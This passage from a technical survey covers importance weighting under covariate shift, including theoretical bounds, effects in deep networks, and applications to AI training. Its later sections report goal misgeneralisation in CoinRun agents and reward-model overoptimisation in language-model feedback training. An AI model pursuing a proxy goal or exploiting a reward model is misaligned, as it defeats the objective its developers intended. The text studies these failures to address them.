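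Their result uses two Fisher information matrices, I_S for the source and I_T for the target. Each is the average, over its own inputs, of the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the true parameter β*. The source matrix describes how precisely the source data determine each combination of parameters. The target matrix describes how much an error in each combination costs on the target. The two combine as follows:

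1. The target risk is lowest at β*, so its first derivative there is zero. For a nearby β, the excess risk is about ½(β − β*)ᵀ I_T (β − β*).
2. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate from n source examples has a covariance matrix of about I_S⁻¹/n.
3. The expected excess risk is therefore about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n), where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Ge and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk is at most a constant times

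Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · ln(d/δ) / n,

where d is the number of parameters. The bound requires n to exceed a threshold that depends on the model. They also prove a matching lower bound. For any estimator, some true parameter near a given point makes the expected excess risk at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). No other use of the source data, weighted or not, can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant and a logarithm in this worst case.

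Without a shift, the trace equals d. In the line example, the shift raises it from 2 to 3, which gives the 3/n in the table once the log-likelihood is converted to squared error. For linear regression with a standard normal source and a target with mean α and standard deviation s in every coordinate, Ge and colleagues calculate that the trace is ‖α‖² + s²d. If ten coordinates all move by one standard deviation, the trace is 20, so the shift only doubles the number of examples required. The corresponding figure for the weighted fit is about 280,000, because d2 is 22,000.

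The density ratio does not appear in the result, so it can be unbounded. Maximum likelihood estimates the parameters from source examples, and an example can help estimate a slope even if its input is rare in the target. The source inputs must vary in every direction that affects the predictions, because otherwise I_S has no inverse. For example, if a feature is constant in the source, no amount of source data can determine its coefficient.

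In one of their examples, a logistic regression, the source inputs lie on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere moved by a distance r in a direction that does not affect the label. The two surfaces meet only in a set of probability zero, so there is no density ratio and weighting is impossible, yet the excess risk of maximum likelihood is of order (d + r²)/n. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems for uncovered inputs, because those theorems depend on alternative labelling rules that a parametric form holding everywhere rules out.

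The guarantee may also need a large sample. For the logistic example, the sample-size threshold is proportional to d⁴(1 + r⁶), ignoring logarithms. With d = 10 and r = 1, this expression equals 20,000 before constants and logarithms are included. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not be tight.

For misspecified models, they prove that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameter when weighted maximum likelihood does not. Their finite-sample bound for the weighted version requires the weights to be bounded. For only one specially constructed problem, they show that the weighted version is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

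Ge and colleagues suggest that their result is increasingly relevant because large models can represent almost any relation and are therefore approximately correct. But the model in the slightly bent line example is also approximately correct, and weighting still does better once the sample is large enough. How close to correct a model must be for unweighted training to do as well depends on n and d2.

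### Kernel regression when the weights have a maximum

Kernel ridge regression is far more flexible than parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters, because it fits functions from an infinite-dimensional class. Its penalty λ·‖f‖², which appeared earlier, is larger for rougher functions. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) studied kernel ridge regression without weights when the true function f* belongs to the class and no weight exceeds B.

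Let σ² be the noise variance, and let μ₁, μ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the kernel under the target distribution, which measure how much room the class gives to successively finer patterns. If λ is at least of order 1/n, then with high probability the average squared error over the target is at most

4λB·‖f*‖² + 80σ²B · (ln n / n) · Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λB).

The first term is the squared bias from the penalty. The second is the variance, and the sum in it is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λB, which is the effective number of parameters. The bound follows largely from the fact that, for any function g, the target average of g² equals the source average of w·g², which is at most B times the source average of g². Any pattern with a large average square on the target therefore has at least 1/B of that average square on the source.

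Two cases show what the bound implies:

- If only D eigenvalues are above zero, as in linear or polynomial regression, the error is of order σ²·B·D·ln n / n.
- If μⱼ shrinks like 1/j², as for some spline kernels, the error is of order (σ²·B·ln n / n)^(2/3).

Ma and colleagues also construct, for every B, a source and target for which no estimator can beat these rates with the logarithmic factor removed. Unweighted ridge regression is therefore minimax optimal up to that factor. The lower bound is for the worst pair of distributions with a given B, so an easier shift may increase the amount of data needed by much less than a factor of B.

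The developer doesn't need the individual weights, but the best penalty λ can depend on the maximum weight B. In the second case, the best λ is proportional to B^(−1/3), so when B is 8, the best penalty is half the one that is best for the source. If the developer kept the source penalty, the inequality above would guarantee only that the target error is at most B times the source error. The smaller penalty reduces that factor to B^(2/3), which is 100 instead of 1,000 when B is 1,000.

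This adjustment explains why another way of controlling complexity can do much worse than ridge regression under covariate shift. The method minimises the squared error over all functions with a norm of at most 1. Without a shift, it is also minimax optimal if the true function has norm 1. Under covariate shift, Ma and colleagues found a pair of distributions, with eigenvalues that shrink at least as fast as 1/j², for which its worst-case error is at least of order B³/n². When B grows like n^(2/3), this error stays above a fixed constant, while the error of ridge regression shrinks like n^(−2/9), ignoring logarithms. The two formulas imply a gap only when B is larger than about n^(4/7), so the result concerns severe shifts.

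The constrained method fails because it chooses the function in the ball that is closest to the data under the source distribution, and that function can be far from the truth under the target distribution. Ridge regression with the right penalty can choose a function outside the ball. In simulations on these difficult problems, with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the norm of the function fitted by ridge regression rose steadily with B, although the true function's norm was 1. Even with unweighted training, the usual ways of preventing overfitting may need to change under covariate shift.

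### Kernel regression when only d2 is finite

The inequality behind the unweighted bound fails if the weights have no maximum, which can happen even under a tiny shift, as in Shalizi's example.

For these cases, Ma and colleagues return to weighting but cap the weights at √(n·V²), where V² is an upper limit on d2. This cap grows with n at the same rate as the one derived earlier for estimating a single risk. With D non-zero eigenvalues, the error is then of order

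σ² · V² · D · (ln n)³ / n.

This too is optimal up to logarithmic factors. If no weight exceeds B, then d2 is at most B, so the earlier lower bound also applies to the larger family of shifts with d2 at most V². The theorem requires the exact weights and bounded basis functions for the kernel. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the noise is large relative to the true function.

Ma and colleagues contrast their rate of V²D/n with the rate of √(V²D/n) that follows from the 2010 learning bounds. With V² = 2.78, D = 10 and n = 10,000, the first is 0.003 and the second is 0.05, before constants and logarithms. Halving the error bound takes twice as much data at the first rate and four times as much at the second. The faster rate depends on using squared error and a function class that contains the true function. Under these conditions, the excess risk near the truth grows with the square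 of the error in the fit, as in step 1 of the maximum likelihood argument. The 2010 bounds are more general, since they cover any bounded loss and allow the model to be wrong.

### Tail conditions for using source data alone

An optimality result for capped weights does not show that weighting is necessary. Xu and colleagues give conditions under which a predictor trained on source data alone does almost as well on the target as on the source, even if the weights have no maximum. The simplest is that w is sub-exponential, the condition they also use for estimating the ratio. The argument is short:

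1. The target average of the squared error is the source average of w times the squared error.
2. Where w is at most c·ln n, for a suitable constant c, this contributes at most c·ln n times the source error.
3. Larger weights are so rare that they contribute only about 1/n, as long as the predictions are bounded and the true function doesn't have very heavy tails.

The target error therefore exceeds the source error by a factor of order ln n, plus a small remainder. Two further results cover heavier-tailed weights with a finite d2. If w grows no faster than the m-th power of the input's size and large inputs are exponentially rare, the factor is (ln n)^m. If w grows exponentially and the inputs have tails like those of a normal distribution, the factor is exp(c·√(ln n)) for some constant c. This case includes two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. The factor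 grows more slowly than any power of n, so it does not change the exponent of the convergence rate, but it can be large at ordinary sample sizes.

Their simulations compared three neural networks with the same architecture. The first used only the labelled source data, the second used estimated weights, and the third used the true weights. The inputs had five features with gamma distributions, chosen so that d2 was 6. Each network learned two functions at once, one of which had a sudden jump. The table gives the mean squared error on the target, averaged over 100 runs:

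| Noise (standard deviation) | Source examples | No weights | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.62 | 2.08 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 2.00 | 3.69 | 2.44 |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.48 | 1.34 | 0.85 |

Unweighted training had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of noise and sample size. The true weights did much better than the estimated ones, so estimation error explains only part of the harm from weighting. The comparison did not include capped weights or powers of the weights, which might have narrowed the gap.

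All of these conditions bound the target error by a multiple of the source error, so they help only if the source error becomes small, which it does not when the model is misspecified. Xu and colleagues also warn that a source-only estimator is not always nearly optimal, and cite the constrained regression of Ma and colleagues as a counterexample.

### Flexible models that are still wrong

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, consider kernel ridge regression when the true function lies outside the class. They define its projection as the function in the class closest to it in mean squared distance. This projection depends on the distribution over which the squared distance is averaged, just as the best constant did in the first example.

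They prove that ridge regression with a weight function v converges to the projection under the distribution with density v·q, where q is the source density. Equal weights therefore give the projection for the source, and the density ratio gives the one for the target. With any weights other than the density ratio, the error bound includes a term that shrinks as n grows and a term that doesn't, which is the distance between the projection for those weights and the projection for the target.

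The second part vanishes if the class contains the truth, because every projection is then the truth. It also vanishes if the projection exists and the class is universal, which means it can approximate any function arbitrarily closely. The Gaussian kernel gives a universal class, but linear kernels, polynomial kernels, additive kernels (which ignore interactions between features) and approximations with a fixed number of random features do not. A model with many parameters can therefore still need correction if its structure excludes the true relation.

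Gogolashvili and colleagues simulated a normal source with mean 0 and variance 0.5 and a normal target with mean 1.5 and variance 0.3, which gives a d2 of about 27. With a Gaussian kernel and a smooth true function, the unweighted fit had a slightly lower error at the best penalty. When they replaced the true function with one that was almost a step, weighting did better. A Gaussian kernel can approximate that function too, but a close approximation has a very large norm, which makes the penalty large. Weighting can therefore help in a finite sample even when the class is universal. With polynomial kernels and the smooth function, weighting clearly helped a straight line, the least flexible of the seven degrees they tried.

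### How to tell which case applies

A developer can start by training the model with and without weights and comparing the two fits' predictions on unlabelled target inputs. If the model is correct, the predictions should differ only by sampling error. In the line example with 1,000 source examples, the typical difference would be about 0.07, but it would be about 0.45 if the label were x + 0.2x² plus noise. In large samples, errors in the weights cannot explain such a gap, because a correct model converges to the same fit under any positive weights that depend only on the input. The comparison is weak when d2 is large, because the weighted fit is then too noisy to show a moderate bias.

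The residuals of the unweighted fit give a second check. If the model is correct, they should average about zero everywhere, including among the source inputs with the largest weights. If they are consistently positive or consistently negative among those inputs, the model is wrong where the target has most of its inputs. The developer can then add flexibility, such as squared terms or interactions, and see whether the weighted and unweighted fits become more similar.

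Neither check can prove that a model is correct. At the sample size where the weighted and unweighted lines have equal target error, a standard test for an x² term on the source data, with a 5% false alarm rate, would detect the bend in only about 30% of samples. With a bend that the test detects half the time, the unweighted error is already about 1.5 times the weighted error. A developer who weights only after a significant test result will therefore sometimes do worse than one who always weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* avoids this all-or-nothing decision by combining fits that use different powers of the weights.

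Even if unweighted training finds the best predictor for the target distribution, the developer still needs weighted held-out losses or some labelled target examples to estimate the predictor's error rate on that distribution.

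## Does weighting change what a large neural network learns?

Importance weighting usually works by allowing more errors on training examples with small weights in return for fewer on examples with large ones. This trade-off may not arise for a large neural network, because many networks have enough parameters to fit every training example. If the loss is zero on every example, the weighted empirical risk is zero whatever the weights are. Many different predictors can fit the training data perfectly and still disagree on new inputs. They all have the same weighted risk, so which one the network learns depends on how training proceeds.

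### Logistic loss on separable data

The clearest case is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of x·θ for an input x and a parameter vector θ. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin of an example is m = y·(x·θ), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), which is close to exp(−m) when m is large.

Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some θ gives every example a positive margin. Making that θ longer always lowers the loss, so gradient descent never reaches a minimum and θ grows without limit. The predicted labels depend only on its direction, and fixed positive weights do not affect the direction it eventually takes:

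1. Since w·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w)), a weight of w has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w.
2. This reduction is fixed while the margins keep growing, so it becomes negligible in proportion to them.
3. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss. Training therefore turns θ towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of θ. This maximum-margin direction depends only on where the examples lie.

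*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

Two training examples are enough to show how slowly the weights lose their effect. Put a positive example with weight 256 at x = 1 and a negative example with weight 1 at x = −1, and fit a slope and an intercept. If training starts from zero and follows the gradient of the exponential loss exp(−m) in very small steps, an example with weight w has a margin of ln(1 + 2wt) at time t:

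| Training time t | Margin of the heavy example | Margin of the light example | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | 13.1 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1 | 14.5 | −0.16 |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |

The classifier gets both examples right throughout. The difference between their margins settles at ln 256, about 5.5, while the margins keep growing, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint, where equal weights would have put it from the start.

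Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that this slow rate is general. For separable data and weights between 1/M and M, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by ln t, and the weights affect only the constant. If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that fits the inseparable examples.

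### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether realistic networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They tried 17 ratios of class weights, from 256:1 to 1:256, with nine random initialisations per ratio, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data).

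Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs followed the weights. This effect faded, and by the end the share was not clearly related to the weights for most ratios. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random initialisation. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine initialisations, which removes some of the random variation.

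Importance weights also lost their effect when BERT, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned (trained further) to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. But the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect, and developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four, so weights may still matter in ordinary fine-tuning.

One objection is that cats and dogs are distinct enough for a single classifier to label them all correctly, which would make weighting unnecessary anyway, as it is for a correctly specified statistical model. Byrd and Lipton addressed this by flipping 5% of the training labels. No classifier could then correctly predict every label that might be generated this way, but the network could still fit all the labels in the training sample, and the weights still had little effect.

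These experiments weighted examples by class, as one would for label shift. The separable-data argument holds for any fixed positive weights, including weights that depend on the input.

### Regularisation, early stopping and discarding examples

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the parameter vector, restored some of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the size of the parameters. An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, so the fixed shift of ln w remains a noticeable part of each margin, whereas dropout doesn't penalise large parameters.

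In the two-example problem with weights of 256 and 1, adding a penalty of (λ/2)·‖θ‖² leaves the final boundary at −0.30 when λ is 0.001 and at −0.18 when λ is 0.000001. Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence on λ because the density ratio should determine the size of the correction, and the penalty has no obvious connection to that ratio.

Early stopping has the same drawback, since the correction depends on when training stops. In a test of label shift with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, weighting improved accuracy early on, but the benefit faded with further training. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also preserved some effect of the weighting, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

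Discarding examples had a different effect from weighting them. Removing part of one class moved the network's predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss did not reverse this. The network can still fit an example with a tiny weight, but a removed example places no constraint on it. Rejection sampling may therefore correct a shift where weighting does not, although it can waste much of the data.

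Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated part of this work on a smaller scale, with seven weight ratios from 128:1 to 1:128 and three initialisations. The weights' effect on classifying cats and dogs disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation restored some of it, but dropout did not. Vo also tested a covariate shift by training networks to tell animals from vehicles and changing the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, between training and testing. Every method scored about 50%, as did training without any shift. Since similar networks can tell cats from dogs with over 80% accuracy, this chance-level result suggests a problem with the experiment and is not useful evidence about weighting.

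### What the weights change before training ends

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early benefit with a simplified network that can fit any labels. Half the classes have R times as many examples as the others. Unweighted training first learns to tell the common classes apart, then to separate common from rare classes, and finally to tell the rare classes apart. The last step takes √R times as long as the first. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency reduces this factor to at most √2, however large R is. With R = 10, the factor is 3.2 without the weights and 1.13 with them. Training reaches the same final solution either way.

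The same order appeared in a small convolutional network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10. Without weights, the network began to tell the rare digits apart at about step 183. With weights, it was learning all the distinctions by step 70. The theory uses squared loss and describes only the training data, so it does not show how much early stopping improves accuracy on new inputs.

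For new inputs, Xu, Ye and Ruan prove a bound for networks with H layers. Scale the parameters to length 1 and choose any threshold γ above zero. With high probability, the target error is at most

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · [1 if the margin of example i is below γ, otherwise 0] + C·√d2 / (γ · H^((H−1)/2) · √n),

plus a smaller term, where w is the density ratio and C is the largest length of an input. If the network fits every example, setting γ equal to its smallest margin makes the first term zero. The second term remains, so a perfect fit does not remove the dependence on d2. The factor √d2 is 1.67 in the easy/hard example and about 148 when ten coordinates shift by one standard deviation.

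The weights used in training affect this bound only through the margins. When training runs for a limited number of steps, a large weight on an example pushes the boundary away from it, as in the table above. If examples with large density ratios have larger margins, γ can be higher before those examples count in the first term.

### A loss that preserves the effect of the weights

The maximum-margin solution can perform poorly on the target distribution. Wang and colleagues studied two classes whose inputs form separate clusters, with many more features than examples. The training set has τ times as many examples of one class as of the other, while the test set is balanced. When τ is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8, because the rare class has little effect on it.

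They trace the problem to the exponential tail of the loss and replace it with a polynomial one. Once the margin m passes a chosen threshold, their loss falls roughly as 1/m^α. Doubling θ then divides the loss on every example by about 2^α, so the weighted losses keep their relative sizes as θ grows. Under an exponential tail, doubling θ squares each exp(−m), so as θ grows, differences between margins soon outweigh any difference between weights.

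In the two-example problem with α = 1, the final margins are proportional to the cube root of the weights. The heavy example ends with 6.3 times the margin of the light one, and the boundary settles at −0.73 instead of returning to 0. A similar cube root appears in Wang and colleagues' theorem, which weights the rare class by about τ³ instead of the usual density ratio, τ. For a 10:1 imbalance, that means a weight of about 1,000. With these weights, the test error is at most

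exp(−c · (n/τ) · ‖μ‖⁴/d),

where ‖μ‖ is the distance of each cluster's centre from the origin, d is the number of features and c is a constant. In some cases this bound tends to zero while the maximum-margin error stays above 1/8.

They also trained neural networks past the point of perfect training accuracy, on images of cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance and on photographs of faces in which hair colour was correlated with gender. Weighting improved accuracy with the polynomial loss, and raising the weights to the power 3/2 or 2 improved it further. Weighting had little effect with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Early stopping helped with both losses. After extensive tuning, one competing method, which rescales the network's outputs by class, was about 2% more accurate on the cats and dogs. The theory covers only linear classifiers and label shift, so the right power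 of the weights for a neural network under covariate shift is unknown.

### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights as training proceeds. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, raises the weights of groups on which the current loss is high. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that such methods can end in the same place as unweighted training. (ERM is empirical risk minimisation.) For a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, the argument is geometric:

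1. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to θ. The weights change the multiples but not the inputs.
2. The total change in θ is therefore always a combination of the n training inputs.
3. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such change fits all the labels.
4. Any weighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero must arrive there.

The end point of training depends on the training inputs, the labels and the starting parameters. For very wide neural networks, the difference between the predictions of weighted and unweighted training shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4, provided that each importance weight converges to a positive value. A weak L2 penalty changes little. If the regularised network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised, unweighted training by order √ε. The weights matter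 only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may behave differently from very wide ones and that their results assume long training. They add that reweighting methods usually failed to beat unweighted training in benchmark studies of real applications, even with early stopping.

Dynamic importance weighting avoids part of this argument by letting some weights fall close to zero. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, start from a circular problem. Estimating weights for images requires good features, good features come from a trained network, and training the network properly requires the weights. Their method alternates between the two tasks:

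1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch from a small labelled set that represents the target.
2. Compute the current network's loss on every example in both batches.
3. Use kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the distribution of training losses resemble that of the target losses.
4. Update the network with these weights, then repeat with new batches.

The gains were large when many training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random and 1,000 correctly labelled images as the target set, the method reached 80.4% accuracy. Weights estimated once from an already trained network's losses gave 76.4%, and kernel mean matching on the raw images gave 44.3%. The method gave mislabelled examples low weights, so the network did not have to fit them.

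That is a different task from correcting covariate shift, in which the labels are correct and every training example that could occur in the target has a positive weight. The paper's other test, on class imbalance, is closer to covariate shift. For photographs of clothing with a 200:1 imbalance, accuracy was 79.1% without weights, 80.2% with the true weights and 81.4% with dynamic weights, but results varied by one to two points between runs. At 100:1, the true weights gave no improvement.

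The original method was too slow for ImageNet-1K, a standard set of over a million photographs. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full matching calculation with a few gradient steps, usually one, starting from each example's previous weight. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 57.7% without weights to between 63.3% and 65.9%, depending on how the method measured the mismatch. These experiments again covered label noise and class imbalance, not covariate shift.

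### Pretrained models and a single pass over the data

The argument from perfect fit does not apply directly to a language model that sees each training text once. The model cannot memorise the text through repetition, and its loss stays well above zero because many continuations of a sentence are plausible. Each update uses new examples, so the expected value of the weighted gradient is the gradient of the target risk. Weighting can therefore influence training throughout, but the noise in each step grows with d2, so a severe shift could require much larger batches.

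The earlier argument can apply again when a model trains on the same data many times. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares one pass over 96 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with 96 passes over one billion, and describes the repeated passes as prone to overfitting.

Even in a single pass over the data, a sufficiently flexible model may not need weights that depend only on the preceding text, because they don't change the best prediction for each context. Weights that depend on the predicted token do change it. If the next word is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, weighting B five times as heavily makes the best prediction 64% for A and 36% for B. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) notes that with unlimited data, equal weights are preferable because they lead the model to the true distribution of the training text. With limited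 data, unequal weights may help by concentrating training on useful tokens.

Importance weights can also matter when only part of a pretrained model is fine-tuned. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies networks in which only the last layer is retrained, with fewer parameters than examples. Such a layer generally cannot fit every example, so the importance weights influence which errors it makes.

Language model developers use weights widely. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes reweighting of individual examples and whole domains of text, including one method that approximates importance weights with a pretrained model and a validation set. *DataFlex* (2026) lists methods that favour examples with a high loss or a close resemblance to validation data. In *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025), a separate model learns the weights, and the examples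 it favours change during training. Most of these weights measure how useful an example is for training, rather than how much more common it is in the target than in the source, so their success doesn't show how well density-ratio weights correct covariate shift in a single pass.

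## Where do these limits matter in training and testing AI systems?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, suggested using importance weights to estimate how well a model would perform on a new distribution and to retrain it for that distribution. It also warned that the variance of the estimate is very large or infinite unless the two distributions are close, and that the covariate shift assumption is untestable, so a system that relies on it could fail without anyone noticing. Both limits now affect how developers train and test game-playing agents and language models.

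### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent, a program trained to choose actions that earn reward, starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Only the coin gives reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. In another test, the agent could pass through the end wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stays competent but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

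Here the inputs are the levels, and the reward rule stays the same. If the coin is always at the end in training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every training level. No weighting of those levels can separate the two goals, just as no weighting can separate two labelling rules that agree on all covered inputs. If deployment never puts the coin at the end, the exact weight of every training level is zero.

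Suppose instead that the coin is elsewhere in 2% of training levels and in every deployment level. Training levels with the coin elsewhere get a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and the rest get zero, so d2 is 50 and the ESS is 2% of n. With 100,000 training levels, the weighted estimate averages over about 2,000 of them, and a success rate near 60% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. With 1,000 levels, it averages over about 20, and the standard error is 11 points.

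Training needed no weights, however. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and larger shares improved it further. A likely reason is that going for the coin works on every level, so an agent that learns to do so loses nothing on the other 98%. As with a correctly specified model, the agent needs the rare levels only to learn which rule is right.

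Training can still produce the wrong goal when 2% of levels distinguish it from the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that if at most a share ε of training levels distinguish the two goals, some policy that pursues the wrong goal comes within ε of the best possible average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that stops slightly short of the best reward can therefore end with that policy. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, while in the third about 1% was enough to avoid this.

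They also tested methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward and train on those levels more often. Because a program generates the levels, these methods can supply more of the rare levels instead of giving large weights to a few. In one game, all of the methods worked when only 1% of the generated levels distinguished the goals. But a method that only replays generated levels can't help if none of them distinguish the goals. In the most complex game, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable reward poorly.

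Training data doesn't always have to cover every test case either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with training coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then succeeded with coins anywhere. The density ratio can't explain this, since most of the test positions never occurred in training and the network had to extrapolate to them. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the corner where the reward usually was until the region where it could appear in training was quite large.

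In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show how a success rate can mislead. Their agent, trained with the coin at the end of each level, still got the coin in 59% of 50,000 levels where its position was random. A simple program that always moved or jumped right got it in 55.5%, so the agent was mostly collecting coins that happened to be in its path. The researchers then applied a proprietary method to 50 test levels without reward information. It produced two candidate reward rules, and a person could pick the right one by comparing two images. After further training with that rule, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels. The unlabelled test levels were enough to show that the goal was ambiguous, but resolving the ambiguity required one piece of information about which goal was right.

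### Reward models and later policies

A similar shift arises when developers train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of responses from an early version of the model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. During this training, the responses become less like the ones people compared. The reward model's scores keep rising, but the quality of the responses can stall or fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

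*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as covariate shift with a misspecified model. The method periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted to represent the current policy (the language model at that point in training). Each pair's weight is the current policy's probability of producing both responses divided by the early policy's probability of producing them. The method assumes that people's choice between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote them, so the preference probabilities cancel from the ratio.

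This setting removes two of the usual difficulties. The developer can calculate the density ratio exactly, because both policies assign a probability to every response. The support condition also holds, because these probabilities are never zero. The variance remains a problem. If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens in a pair 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight, so a weight of that size would make the bound useless.

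In practice, they used much flatter weights. They divided the current policy's probability by a mixture of 90% early and 10% current policy, then raised the result to the power 0.001. No pair can have a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that the current policy is 10⁴³ times less likely to produce than the early policy still has a weight of 0.91, so this is very close to unweighted training.

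The method nevertheless did well on a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both figures are averages over three random seeds and are based on a larger reward model's scores instead of human judgements.

The method also changes the training penalty. PPO subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, and Ackermann and colleagues move the reference forward at each stage. They tested this change separately, with one seed per method:

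| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference gives most of the gain without any weights. The full method adds between 1.1 and 4.2 points, while PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds in the main experiment. The results are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but they only weakly support the use of weights.

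*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) avoids importance weights by continually adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy. It reports faster training and better results on an evaluation dataset. Such methods must still assume something about how preferences carry over, because matching the inputs alone does not determine the labels.

### Ratios for whole responses

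Reinforcement learning also uses ratios in the policy updates. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and the policy being trained then differs from the one that produced the batch. The exact weight of a response is the product of its token ratios, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it in a related method for supervised fine-tuning. Each token ratio is the token's probability under the new policy, given the preceding text, divided by its probability under the old policy.

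Suppose that every token ratio has a second moment of 1.001 whatever came before it, which means that it typically differs from 1 by about 3%. The second moments multiply from token to token, as they did across shifted coordinates, so a response of T tokens has d2 = 1.001^T:

| Tokens in the response | d2 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 20,000 | 480 million |

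Changes too small to notice in any one token therefore make exact weighting impractical for long responses.

PPO and a popular variant, GRPO, use each token's own ratio instead of the product. This keeps the variance low, but it corrects only for changes in the probability of the next token, not for changes in how often the preceding text occurs. PPO also limits the ratio to a range around 1, typically plus or minus 0.1 to 0.2. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio leaves that range.

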